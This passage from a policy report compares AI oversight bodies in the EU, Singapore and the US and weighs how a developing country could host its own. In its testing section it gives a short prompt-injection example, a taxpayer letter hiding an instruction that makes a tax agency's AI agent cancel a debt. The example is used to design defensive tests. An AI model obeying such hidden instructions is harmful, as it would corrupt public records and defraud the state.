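The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the powers that the British institute lacks. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises a comparison by three researchers who considered the Office's mandate "much broader and stronger" than those of the first safety institutes. The Office enforces the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act for general-purpose models, but the Act leaves many rules on particular uses of AI to national authorities, so the researchers go a little too far in describing the Office as regulating the whole AI market.

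Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, a company must notify the Commission when its model reaches a set level of capability. The Act presumes that a model has reached that level if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must then test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the Office. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have someone to contact.

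If the Office has doubts, it can demand documents. If these do not settle the matter, it can evaluate the model and require access through an API or even to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

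Kore and Dhawan note that the EU put its AI safety unit inside the office that implements the AI Act, so the people who test a model work beside the people who can order changes to it. This arrangement provides the formal route from findings to action that Wählisch finds lacking elsewhere.

The powers are too new to have much of a record. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The main achievement before then was a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Because the signatories expected fines later, their commitments may last longer than ones based on goodwill. After only a few months of enforcement, it is too early to know whether the Office will use its strongest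 powers against a large American company, or how the US government would respond.

Legislation also moves slowly. Kore and Dhawan describe the tension between institutes that can change their tests quickly and regulators that depend on fixed legislative cycles. For example, lawmakers chose the computing threshold to suit the models of 2024, and developers have since found ways to build more capable models with less training.

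For an importing country, the bigger obstacle is market size. Foreign companies comply with the Act because they want to sell to about 450 million people, many of them rich. A lower-middle-income state of 50 million could pass a word-for-word translation of the Act within a year, but a developer facing a recall order from that state might comply, ignore it, or block the country's users. Blocking them could hurt local firms more than the developer.

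### Singapore's testing tools and standards

Singapore, with about six million people, built its reputation in the field on AI Verify, a voluntary framework for testing AI systems. Its media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the framework in 2022. In 2023 it released the software as open source and set up a foundation, with companies as members, to develop it further.

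Companies use AI Verify to test their own AI systems. The software runs technical checks, such as whether the system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. Staff also answer questions about how they manage the system, and attach documents as evidence. The company can then show customers or a regulator a report on the system against 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not certify systems as safe.

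The original software could only test systems that classify or predict from tables and images, so it could not test language models. In 2024 the foundation released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for running standard tests and red-teaming on them. The same year, Singapore assigned the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

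Singapore has gained considerable influence with these modest means. In a 2025 pilot it paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, so that both sides could learn what testing a working product involves. Its institute led partners in the international network in testing models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Singapore also worked with the American standards agency NIST to map AI Verify onto NIST's risk framework, which lets a firm use the same evidence in both countries.

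AI Verify's weakness is that the company chooses what to test and sees the results first. A firm can leave out a dangerous product, and nothing in the voluntary scheme would reveal it. AI Verify also examines how an organisation uses AI more than what a frontier model can do, so it would not show whether a new model can attack a bank. Singapore depends on foreign developers for that information, much as other importing countries do.

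Singapore is small but not poor, and its strong universities, well-paid officials and many regional offices of technology companies make voluntary cooperation easier to get than in a poorer country. But the checklist part of AI Verify costs little to use. The illustrative country could give the tax agency a shortened version next week, asking who approved the agent's access to taxpayers' records, who can switch it off, and where the agency keeps the logs.

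### Two new names for the American institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last revised on 30 September 2026, now uses it too. The extra "S" is easy to mistake for a misprint, and anyone looking for the centre's work has to search under all three names.

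The change in the centre's work matters more than its new name. The centre used to publish its research, and with the British institute it tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. By November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

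Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The new reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell if someone had, because the centre no longer publishes.

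This is partly because the centre has no law of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one. When a body exists only by a minister's decision, a later minister can change its purpose. Legislation would make that slower, though a hostile government could still leave the director's post empty. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results. The freedom to publish is probably the easiest of these for a developing country to promise.

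The American case also shows the risk of relying on a single foreign source. If the illustrative country's team had read only the American assessments, it would have seen no new warnings from the summer of 2026 onward and might have concluded that the new models were harmless.

### What an importing country can take

An importing country can copy a component if its own staff can do the same work. It can adapt one by keeping the purpose and changing the method or the partners. If it can do neither, it can borrow the existing body's results.

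Testing software is the easiest part to copy, but Inspect needs someone to write the tasks before it can measure anything. In the illustrative country, a programmer at the CERT could write 200 tasks for the tax agency's AI agent. One might be a taxpayer's letter with a hidden instruction to cancel a debt. The tax agency could act on a simple pass or fail. Rebuilding a British cyber range to measure the newest model's hacking skills would be a poor use of the same programmer's time. The run would be too short, so the score would probably understate the model's skills, and a minister might be reassured by it.

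In Britain, links to intelligence agencies let the testers learn about real threats and pass their results to people who can act on them. A national computer emergency response team (CERT) can pass on the results in almost any country. It is also a safer partner than the security service in a country where that service watches journalists or the opposition.

Developing countries can copy only part of the British institute's approach to recruitment. The institute pays most specialists up to £145,000 a year, and some have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join for a "tour of duty". Few developing countries can offer that salary, and fewer have such companies nearby. But the illustrative country needs only one person who understands bank suppliers and one who can test an agent's permissions. People with these skills already work in its banks, universities and CERT. Kore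 and Dhawan mention joint appointments with universities as one way for institutes to share specialists they cannot afford to hire outright.

| Component | What it depends on | Copy, adapt or borrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | A programmer, a computer and some money for model use | Copy | The code is free and works the same everywhere; only the tasks have to be local |
| Published methods | Staff who can follow them, and enough computing for a fair test | Adapt | Foreign tests seldom cover local languages or systems, and a cheap repeat can understate a model's skill |
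| Specialist recruitment | High public salaries, prestige and a supply of people from AI companies | Adapt | The country cannot attract those people, but local engineers can read foreign evidence and test domestic systems |
| Pre-release access | The developer's goodwill and its home government's consent | Borrow | Even Britain lost access for a time; an importing country can use the published results |
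| Links to intelligence agencies | A capable agency, secrecy rules and trust between the staff | Adapt the link, borrow the intelligence | The CERT can pass warnings to those who must act, but few states can collect such intelligence themselves |
| Binding powers | A market that developers will not abandon, and officials who can enforce the law | Adapt | The state can bind the banks and ministries that use a model, though rarely the company that built it |

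## How light-touch review works and what it requires of a state

Light-touch review appeals to governments because it offers an early look at a dangerous model without a licensing office or a new law. The United States has made the most ambitious attempt so far. On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot impose new duties on companies unless a law already gives the president that power, as De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The scheme therefore needs developers to agree to it. American developers agreed partly for reasons that a government in Dhaka or Addis Ababa cannot reproduce, so the scheme may be less suited to a country with no power over developers than it looks.

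### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides whether a particular model crosses that threshold and must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not trigger a review.

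A developer that suspects its model is covered can ask the government whether it is. If the answer is yes, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give the model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public, so the developer could sell the model to everyone else on 2 October or the following spring.

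The length of the review was a compromise. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Another clause rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, and the standards agency NIST is only consulted. The Treasury also had to form a clearinghouse that finds and checks software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches. The clearinghouse may protect more people than the review, since a rural hospital can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw. But the order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the Treasury had made no specific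 budget request for the clearinghouse. It also warns that the scheme will miss risks if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if reviewers have too little time.

### The unpublished framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish it. The Next Web points out that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, so the government could release the framework and still keep the tests secret. It had not done so by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know.

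Most public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, only a limited number of employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version.

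Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what people will use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. Reviewers may also never see a model that the company uses only internally, like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack.

Excluding open-weight models leaves a bigger gap for importing countries. If such models stay about half a year behind closed ones, a skill that triggers a secret review in Washington this winter could appear by next summer in an unreviewed model that anyone can download.

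The participating companies also lack clear rules. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that officials at the August meeting did not let attendees scan or photograph the final text, so the companies have been working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public.

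It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because developers could train a model on published questions, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA fears most. But a government can publish the conditions that trigger a review without publishing the test. De Mooy gives the example of American export controls, which for decades have listed public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) makes a similar contrast with the European Union, which publishes its criteria for classifying AI.

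De Mooy accepts that governments may review models before release, but she objects that without published criteria, reviewers use their own discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. She wants a time limit after which the developer may release the model by default, a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Her criticism of unpublished criteria is persuasive, because a developer cannot prepare for a review if it has to guess what the review will cover.

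The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no independent body can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in research centres that already do classified work for the government and take no money from AI developers.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch around 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this sequence makes the scheme voluntary "in name only".

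The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump. But Dean Ball, who helped draft his administration's AI strategy, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He added that companies could not meet the requirements for approval because the government did not know what they were. Neither author can show that OpenAI agreed out of fear, though it is hard to believe the company ignored what had happened to its competitor.

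The pressure on Anthropic came from export-control powers that the government already had, not from the order. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to use the order to build a compulsory permit system without a law behind it. A state that copied the text of the order could ask companies to cooperate, but it would lack the power that made them take the request seriously.

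The James Madison Institute also fears that officials who control a developer's route to the market could use that power to demand political concessions, such as limits on what a model may say. Neither the Institute nor the Center for American Progress shows that officials have made such a demand. The best defence of the order comes from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, which argues that the government benchmark is the foundation a later compulsory system would need. That is a fair point, but Congress will find it hard to build on a benchmark that few of its members can examine.

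On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, signed another voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the executive order the government examines a model, while under the accord each company mostly examines itself. The company sets up internal controls, assigns a team to check them, hires an outside auditor, and has an independent board committee review the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way to enforce it.

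When US officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The commitments could later matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. Officials in an importing country can use the dates sooner, by writing to each signatory in February 2027 to ask who the auditor is and what the auditor will publish.

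### Published rules, auditors and licences

California and New York took a more open approach in 2025, passing laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to state officials, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027. Because the frameworks are public, a small team in an importing country can compare this year's version with last year's and see which promises the company has removed.

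The weakness of light-touch review is that a company with a poor framework can still comply. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the US state laws necessary but says they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Axios reports that the laws also do not cover what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants compulsory incident reports backed by the power to investigate.

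Illinois's own law, passed in 2026, adds independent audits. An auditor can find out whether a company really ran the tests it described, which readers of a published framework cannot check. But ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises to test for cyberattacks once a year, and does so, passes the first check even if it releases a stronger model every two months. Outside assessors of AI companies also get far less confidential information than auditors in older industries do.

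Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, published in April 2026, proposed a network of private organisations to inspect the largest developers. Under the system described in his later essay, a government agency would license these verifiers, with perhaps one for cyber risks and another for biological risks. They would examine the whole company rather than each model, since a developer produces many models and may soon be updating them daily. The government could require certification, buy only from certified companies, or give those companies some protection from lawsuits. Even without such rules, Ball expects that banks would avoid uncertified developers and insurers would be reluctant to cover them.

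His best argument is that private verifiers could pay staff far more than a ministry could. They could also buy computing power faster. He also thinks that foreign governments would trust a private body more than an arm of the US government, which directly concerns importing countries. A central bank in West Africa, for example, might accept a certificate from an organisation with an international board but hesitate to rely on the NSA.

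Ball concedes the main objection, that verifiers would at first only check whether developers follow their own frameworks. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard and that verifiers would learn by working inside the companies. They might, but they could also grow close to the companies that pay them. ARI doubts that a healthy market of verifiers exists today. It would eventually have two verifiers check each risk and let the government assign one of them, so that developers could not choose both. Ball's argument also calls for some caution because he was about to join OpenAI when he published the essay, though he had argued for private verification well before that. He discusses the move in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

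ARI itself wants binding government examinations. Its proposal covers companies that train a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Regulators would set minimum standards, and permanent teams would examine the companies much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. The examinations would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which the executive order largely leaves out. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model immediately. The halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm.

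Binding examination has the strongest logic of these alternatives, because a developer with a bad result could not simply carry on. But a government would have to hire people who can judge the most advanced models, and be trustworthy enough to hold the power to stop them. Some campaigns go further than ARI. ControlAI has proposed requiring developers to get a licence before training the most powerful models. A licence places the burden of proof on the company and can prevent harm that a later fine could not repair. Ball objects that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one licensing body, and that both the industry and its opponents would put it under political pressure.

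### What the American scheme depends on

American officials can put pressure on Anthropic because the company is in their jurisdiction. The illustrative country's officials would have to ask a foreign court to enforce an order against Anthropic. They have authority over a local bank that uses the model, or a local firm that resells it, but neither has an unreleased version to show them.

The threat of stronger action is just as hard to reproduce. The illustrative country could ban a model, which would hurt its own businesses, or refuse to buy one. Ball's idea of buying only from certified companies also works on a small scale. A contract to supply the tax agency could persuade a local reseller to answer detailed questions, but it would not persuade a developer in California to postpone a launch.

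Market size explains much of the difference. Ball notes that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model earns its revenue evenly over six months, with 40% coming from the United States and 0.2% from the illustrative country. A 30-day delay in the United States costs the developer nearly 7% of the model's revenue, while the same delay in the illustrative country costs about 0.03%, a loss the developer might accept without discussion. Twenty such countries acting together would account for 4% of revenue, still only a tenth of the American share but enough to make the developer consider their request.

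A developer could have good reasons to refuse access even to a government it likes if that government lacks secure facilities. A thief who copied a model's weights from a ministry's server could run the model without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and threat data in federal systems makes those systems a target, and few developing countries protect their servers better than the US government does. The hacked North African technology authority could hardly have promised to keep an unreleased model safe. A developer can reduce the danger by giving testers accounts on its own computers. The testers would still have to protect their passwords and notes, and a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to a criminal even without the model.

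The specialists must understand both AI and hacking, and the American tests also require a security clearance. A clearance from the illustrative country's government would not let its holder see the NSA's benchmark. Even the United States has trouble finding civilian staff. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the country's new Tech Force had been recruiting cyber specialists for weeks but had only ten employees in total when Trump signed the order. The NSA has many experts, so the shortage matters less there than in a country whose CERT employs a dozen people.

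An importing country is therefore unlikely to get exclusive access to a model before release, partly because of its own weakness and partly because US policy may prevent it. Conner asks whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all, and Axios could not determine whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. In September the White House asked two companies to withhold new models temporarily even from Britain's institute. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian analysis of access to frontier models, Reddy observes that within weeks of the order the US government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Users in India had to wait for a decision in which their government had no formal role.

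### What an importing country can keep

The parts of light-touch review that work without power over a developer are mostly rules for the reviewers. A government doesn't need a laboratory to publish its criteria, set itself a deadline and ask every company the same questions. The table shows how the illustrative country might adapt the American scheme.

| Part of the American scheme | Can it work without power over the developer? | Version for the illustrative country (invented) |
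|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | No, because its staff cannot see or run the test | A published list of events that trigger a review |
| Up to 30 days for the review | Yes, as a deadline for officials | 20 working days from a complete file |
| Access before release | No | An ordinary account on the day the model becomes available |
| Joint choice of trusted partners | No, because the developer decides who gets the model | A published list of the institutions that the team warns first |
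| Confidentiality rules | Yes, and a developer may insist on them | A short agreement on who may read a company's answers |

The triggers for a review should be facts that the team can check from its desk. One could be that the developer has placed a model in one of the top two levels of its own cyber risk scale. GPT-6 Astra would qualify because it reached OpenAI's highest level. Companies use different scales, so the list also needs a trigger that does not depend on them, such as a published result from the British institute. A third, local trigger could be any plan by a public body or supervised bank to let an AI agent change records or move money, however modest the model. This would cover the tax agency's agent, which no foreign threshold would catch.

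De Mooy's default to release needs adjustment here. In the United States, it protects a developer from a government that keeps postponing its decision. The illustrative country cannot delay a foreign release, so if the team misses its deadline on a new model, the model arrives without the team's advice. But the state does control the tax agency's agent. If the agency files its plan on Monday 1 March 2027, the team must answer by Friday 26 March. If the team doesn't answer, the agent can start work but may not amend records, so nobody can get a dangerous permission approved by waiting for overworked officials to miss a deadline.

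The team should choose from a short published list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions, a limited trial or refusal, and give its reasons in writing. A small state needs these safeguards at least as much as the United States does. If the criteria were secret, a minister could approve a friend's chatbot and delay a competitor's. The country would then have copied the worst feature of the American scheme without gaining any influence over developers.

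The information request can fit on one page. The team would send it to any developer whose model met a trigger, and ask for a reply within 15 working days:

- How did the company rate this version's cyber capabilities, and which safeguards did it add as a result?
- Which outside organisation tested this version, and may the team read the findings?
- In which of the country's languages did anyone test the safeguards?
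- Has the company reported an incident involving this model to any government?
- Whom can the CERT call at night, and how soon will that person respond?

The developer can answer much of this with little work. It already has to publish a framework in California and report serious incidents in the European Union, so staff can reuse that material. Some companies will still ignore the letter. The team can publish a table of who replied and when, leaving out anything confidential, and a bank choosing between two suppliers can take a missing reply into account.

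## Choosing where in government to place the function

The illustrative country still has to decide which institution will host its oversight team. The host will pay the two or three staff, sign their letters and respond when a bank's director complains about them. The choice matters because a bank will take a letter about an unpatched server more seriously from the central bank than from a university.

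A government can set up a new institute, add a unit to its cyber agency or CERT, open a small coordinating office, give the lead to an existing regulator, or share a body with its neighbours. A hypothetical example helps to compare how these would work. Britain's institute reports that a new model can break into a common type of remote-access server. The same morning, the tax agency asks to let its AI agent amend taxpayers' records. The server problem requires someone to make phone calls quickly, while the tax agency's request requires someone with the authority to refuse it.

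### A new institute

In a new institute, an engineer would read the British report that morning and might try part of the attack on a server like the ones local banks use. A colleague would test the tax agent with forged letters from taxpayers. The director would then send advice to the CERT and the tax agency, but neither would have to follow it. Specialists could check each other's work, and the institute's founding rules could protect their right to publish unwelcome results. However, none of this work could begin until the institute was set up.

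India is still waiting for an institute announced in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities and companies would take on projects around a small centre. The government's IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute, but the IT ministry did not advertise for a director until May 2026.

Official accounts of the institute's progress conflict. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already "working to build AI safety, security, and trust". *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer said 13 safety projects were in place and more would follow once the institute was formally constituted. Both accounts may be roughly right if the work has begun at the spokes. After 20 months India still lacked the hub,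 whose staff would choose tests and report the results to a ministry.

India is unlikely to be short of money for this function. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion), of which 4,563 crore is for computing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). Finding a director whom both engineers and ministers respect is probably harder than finding the money.

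Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, a policy initiative, argues in the Hindustan Times that India should not make the institute "one more administrative unit tucked inside a ministry". He wants its leader to be a scientist of the stature of those who shaped India's atomic energy commission and space agency. His best argument is that the armed forces, which are considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, should not have to rely on the seller's account of how a system performs. India's army, huge market and domestic model builders could give such an institute plenty of work. The illustrative country has far less for an institute to test, and its tax agency needs an opinion in less than two years.

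In July 2026, Malaysia announced its own safety institute within AI Malaysia Berhad, a new permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital (Lowyat.NET, *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*). The institute is to assess and red-team AI systems, train people and support the development of standards. The launch report gives no staff numbers. AI Malaysia lists the institute among the corporation's functions, alongside delivery of the national plan for AI. Those who test AI systems will therefore have the same employer as those who promote AI's use, and the testers' managers may not welcome a finding that delays a popular project.

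### A unit in the cyber agency or CERT

The duty officer at a CERT already has phone numbers for the people who run the networks at banks, hospitals and the power company. On the hypothetical Monday, she could tell them by lunchtime which servers to check, and by evening she could ask who had patched. The tax agency's AI agent would be harder for her to deal with. She could show that a hidden instruction makes it cancel a debt, but a CERT normally only advises, so the agency could go ahead despite her warning.

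A unit inside the agency that already receives AI incident reports also sees those reports. In September 2026, Indian government sources said that a duty to report AI safety incidents to the authorities already exists, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). A new institute would have to persuade whichever agency receives such reports to forward them.

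Cyber agencies can take on technical AI work without becoming safety institutes. In March 2026 Malaysia launched a national platform for AI standards. According to KPMG (2026), CyberSecurity Malaysia built it with support from the national AI office and two standards organisations.

For many African governments, the computer emergency response team (CERT) is the only realistic technical host. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found incident response teams on the continent but no dedicated AI safety institute or office in any country. Kenya belongs to the global network of such institutes without having one, so a country can evidently join before it has built its own.

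South Africa could not easily place the function in a state cybersecurity centre, because it still lacks the one it promised. iAfrica reports that banks and branches of government instead share threat intelligence informally, and that systematic sharing is slow. Companies have set up their own cybersecurity centre. A government in that position might do best to place its AI staff in whichever public office banks already contact.

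South Africa's AI policy is also behind schedule. The government withdrew its draft in April 2026 over fabricated citations, and a new draft is due at Cabinet by March 2027. Any office that relies on foreign evidence can guard against the same mistake by having someone open every source before a minister signs.

Cyber agencies often work closely with the intelligence services, which makes it easier for them to receive secret warnings. This closeness is dangerous where the state spies on its critics, because an AI unit would find it hard to object to a surveillance system run by its colleagues. Segun et al. describe activists' concerns about facial recognition cameras in Uganda, where the police claimed the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects.

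The everyday risk of placing the function in a computer emergency response team (CERT) is that emergencies take up all the unit's time. When ransomware shuts down a hospital, the CERT's manager will ask everyone to help, including the person due to review a new AI model's system card.

### A small coordinating office

A coordinating office relies on people who work for other organisations. On the hypothetical Monday, its two officials would ask the CERT to warn the banks, ask a university to test the tax agent, and put both matters on the agenda for Thursday's meeting of senior civil servants. The tax agency will probably send someone who can make a decision if the office reports to the prime minister, but it may send a trainee to take notes if the office reports to a junior ministry.

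Governments can set up AI offices quickly. According to Bernama, Malaysia's cabinet approved a National AI Office on 28 August 2024 and the prime minister launched it on 12 December. The office operated inside MyDIGITAL Corporation, an existing organisation, until AI Malaysia replaced it in July 2026.

India's experience also suggests that governance groups and committees can be set up faster than safety institutes. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed three institutions that the country's AI guidelines would establish: a governance group, an expert committee and the safety institute. The IT ministry formed the group in April and also set up the committee, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), but the institute had still not been established in October.

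The governance group includes the government's principal scientific adviser, its chief economic adviser and the top civil servants of several departments. Professors and industry associations sit on the expert committee, which is supposed to assess new AI capabilities and point out gaps in regulation. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the governance group will also direct money to AI projects that can show results in 12 to 18 months. The officials who discuss a system's risks may therefore already have promised the prime minister its benefits. The industry associations bring useful knowledge, but their members have products to sell. In a small country, where perhaps three firms understand the technology, the office should at least publish which firms advised it on which issues.

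Nigeria has several bodies with a role in AI but has not settled who is in charge. In June 2026 its communications minister presented a plan for a National AI Trust to guide AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation. Writing on allAfrica, the lawyer Glory Madueke asks which authority could compel someone to disclose data or test results, and who would hear an appeal when the government itself runs the system. Until those questions are answered, a coordinating office can convene meetings about a system such as an AI tax agent but has no power to stop its use.

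### A lead role for an existing regulator

Nigeria already has a review process that would cover a plan like the tax agency's. According to Madueke, public institutions must get clearance for IT projects from NITDA, the country's IT regulator. A reviewer there could refuse to let an AI agent change records, but only if someone asks what the agent can change. NITDA itself also plans to use "agentic AI" to coordinate work across departments, so it may end up judging projects much like its own.

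Companies may ignore a regulator even when it has the necessary powers. Nigerian law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it allows them, gives people a right to human intervention. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission wrote in its 2024 annual report that many organisations seem to ignore the requirement to involve a real human, and called the practice "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission had identified the problem, but lenders were still refusing people without a proper human review.

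Brazil may rely on existing regulators. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would have the data protection authority coordinate the other regulators that deal with AI, but the bill also needed the lower house's approval.

A central bank could respond most strongly to the server warning. On the Monday in the hypothetical example, the governor could order every bank to check its servers by Wednesday, then send inspectors to any that did not answer. None of the other arrangements could do this alone. But the governor has no authority over the tax agency or the hospitals.

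Central banks may also know too little about AI to lead its oversight. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities and 352 financial firms. Forty percent of the firms rated their own use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of the authorities. Another 48% of the authorities were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it.

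These percentages measure the authorities' own use of AI. A supervisor can inspect a bank's chatbot without running one itself, so the gap is weaker evidence of poor supervision than it first appears. More worryingly, only 24% of the authorities collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Without such data, a supervisor cannot tell which banks are affected by a warning about a particular model.

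Among the authorities, 48% said a lack of training held back their own use of AI, and 47% cited a lack of talent. A World Bank official said at the report's launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack the necessary data and skills. A central bank that leads AI oversight would therefore probably have to borrow an engineer.

The survey also found that authorities and industry disagree about who should answer for harm caused by an AI system, and an importing country should expect the same disagreement at home. 38% of the authorities put the main responsibility on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of the industry agreed. The authorities' position is the practical one for an importing country, because its courts at least have jurisdiction over the firm.

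### A body shared by several countries

A regional body could read the British report once on behalf of ten governments and send them all the same analysis that Monday, perhaps with tests in languages that several of them share. The regional staff could not give orders to banks in the member states, so each government would still need someone to receive the analysis, call its banks and decide about its own tax agent.

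Leaders of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). Malaysia had made the network a priority of its year as chair. The declaration alone does not provide the network with testers, and it is unclear who will pay for the network's work.

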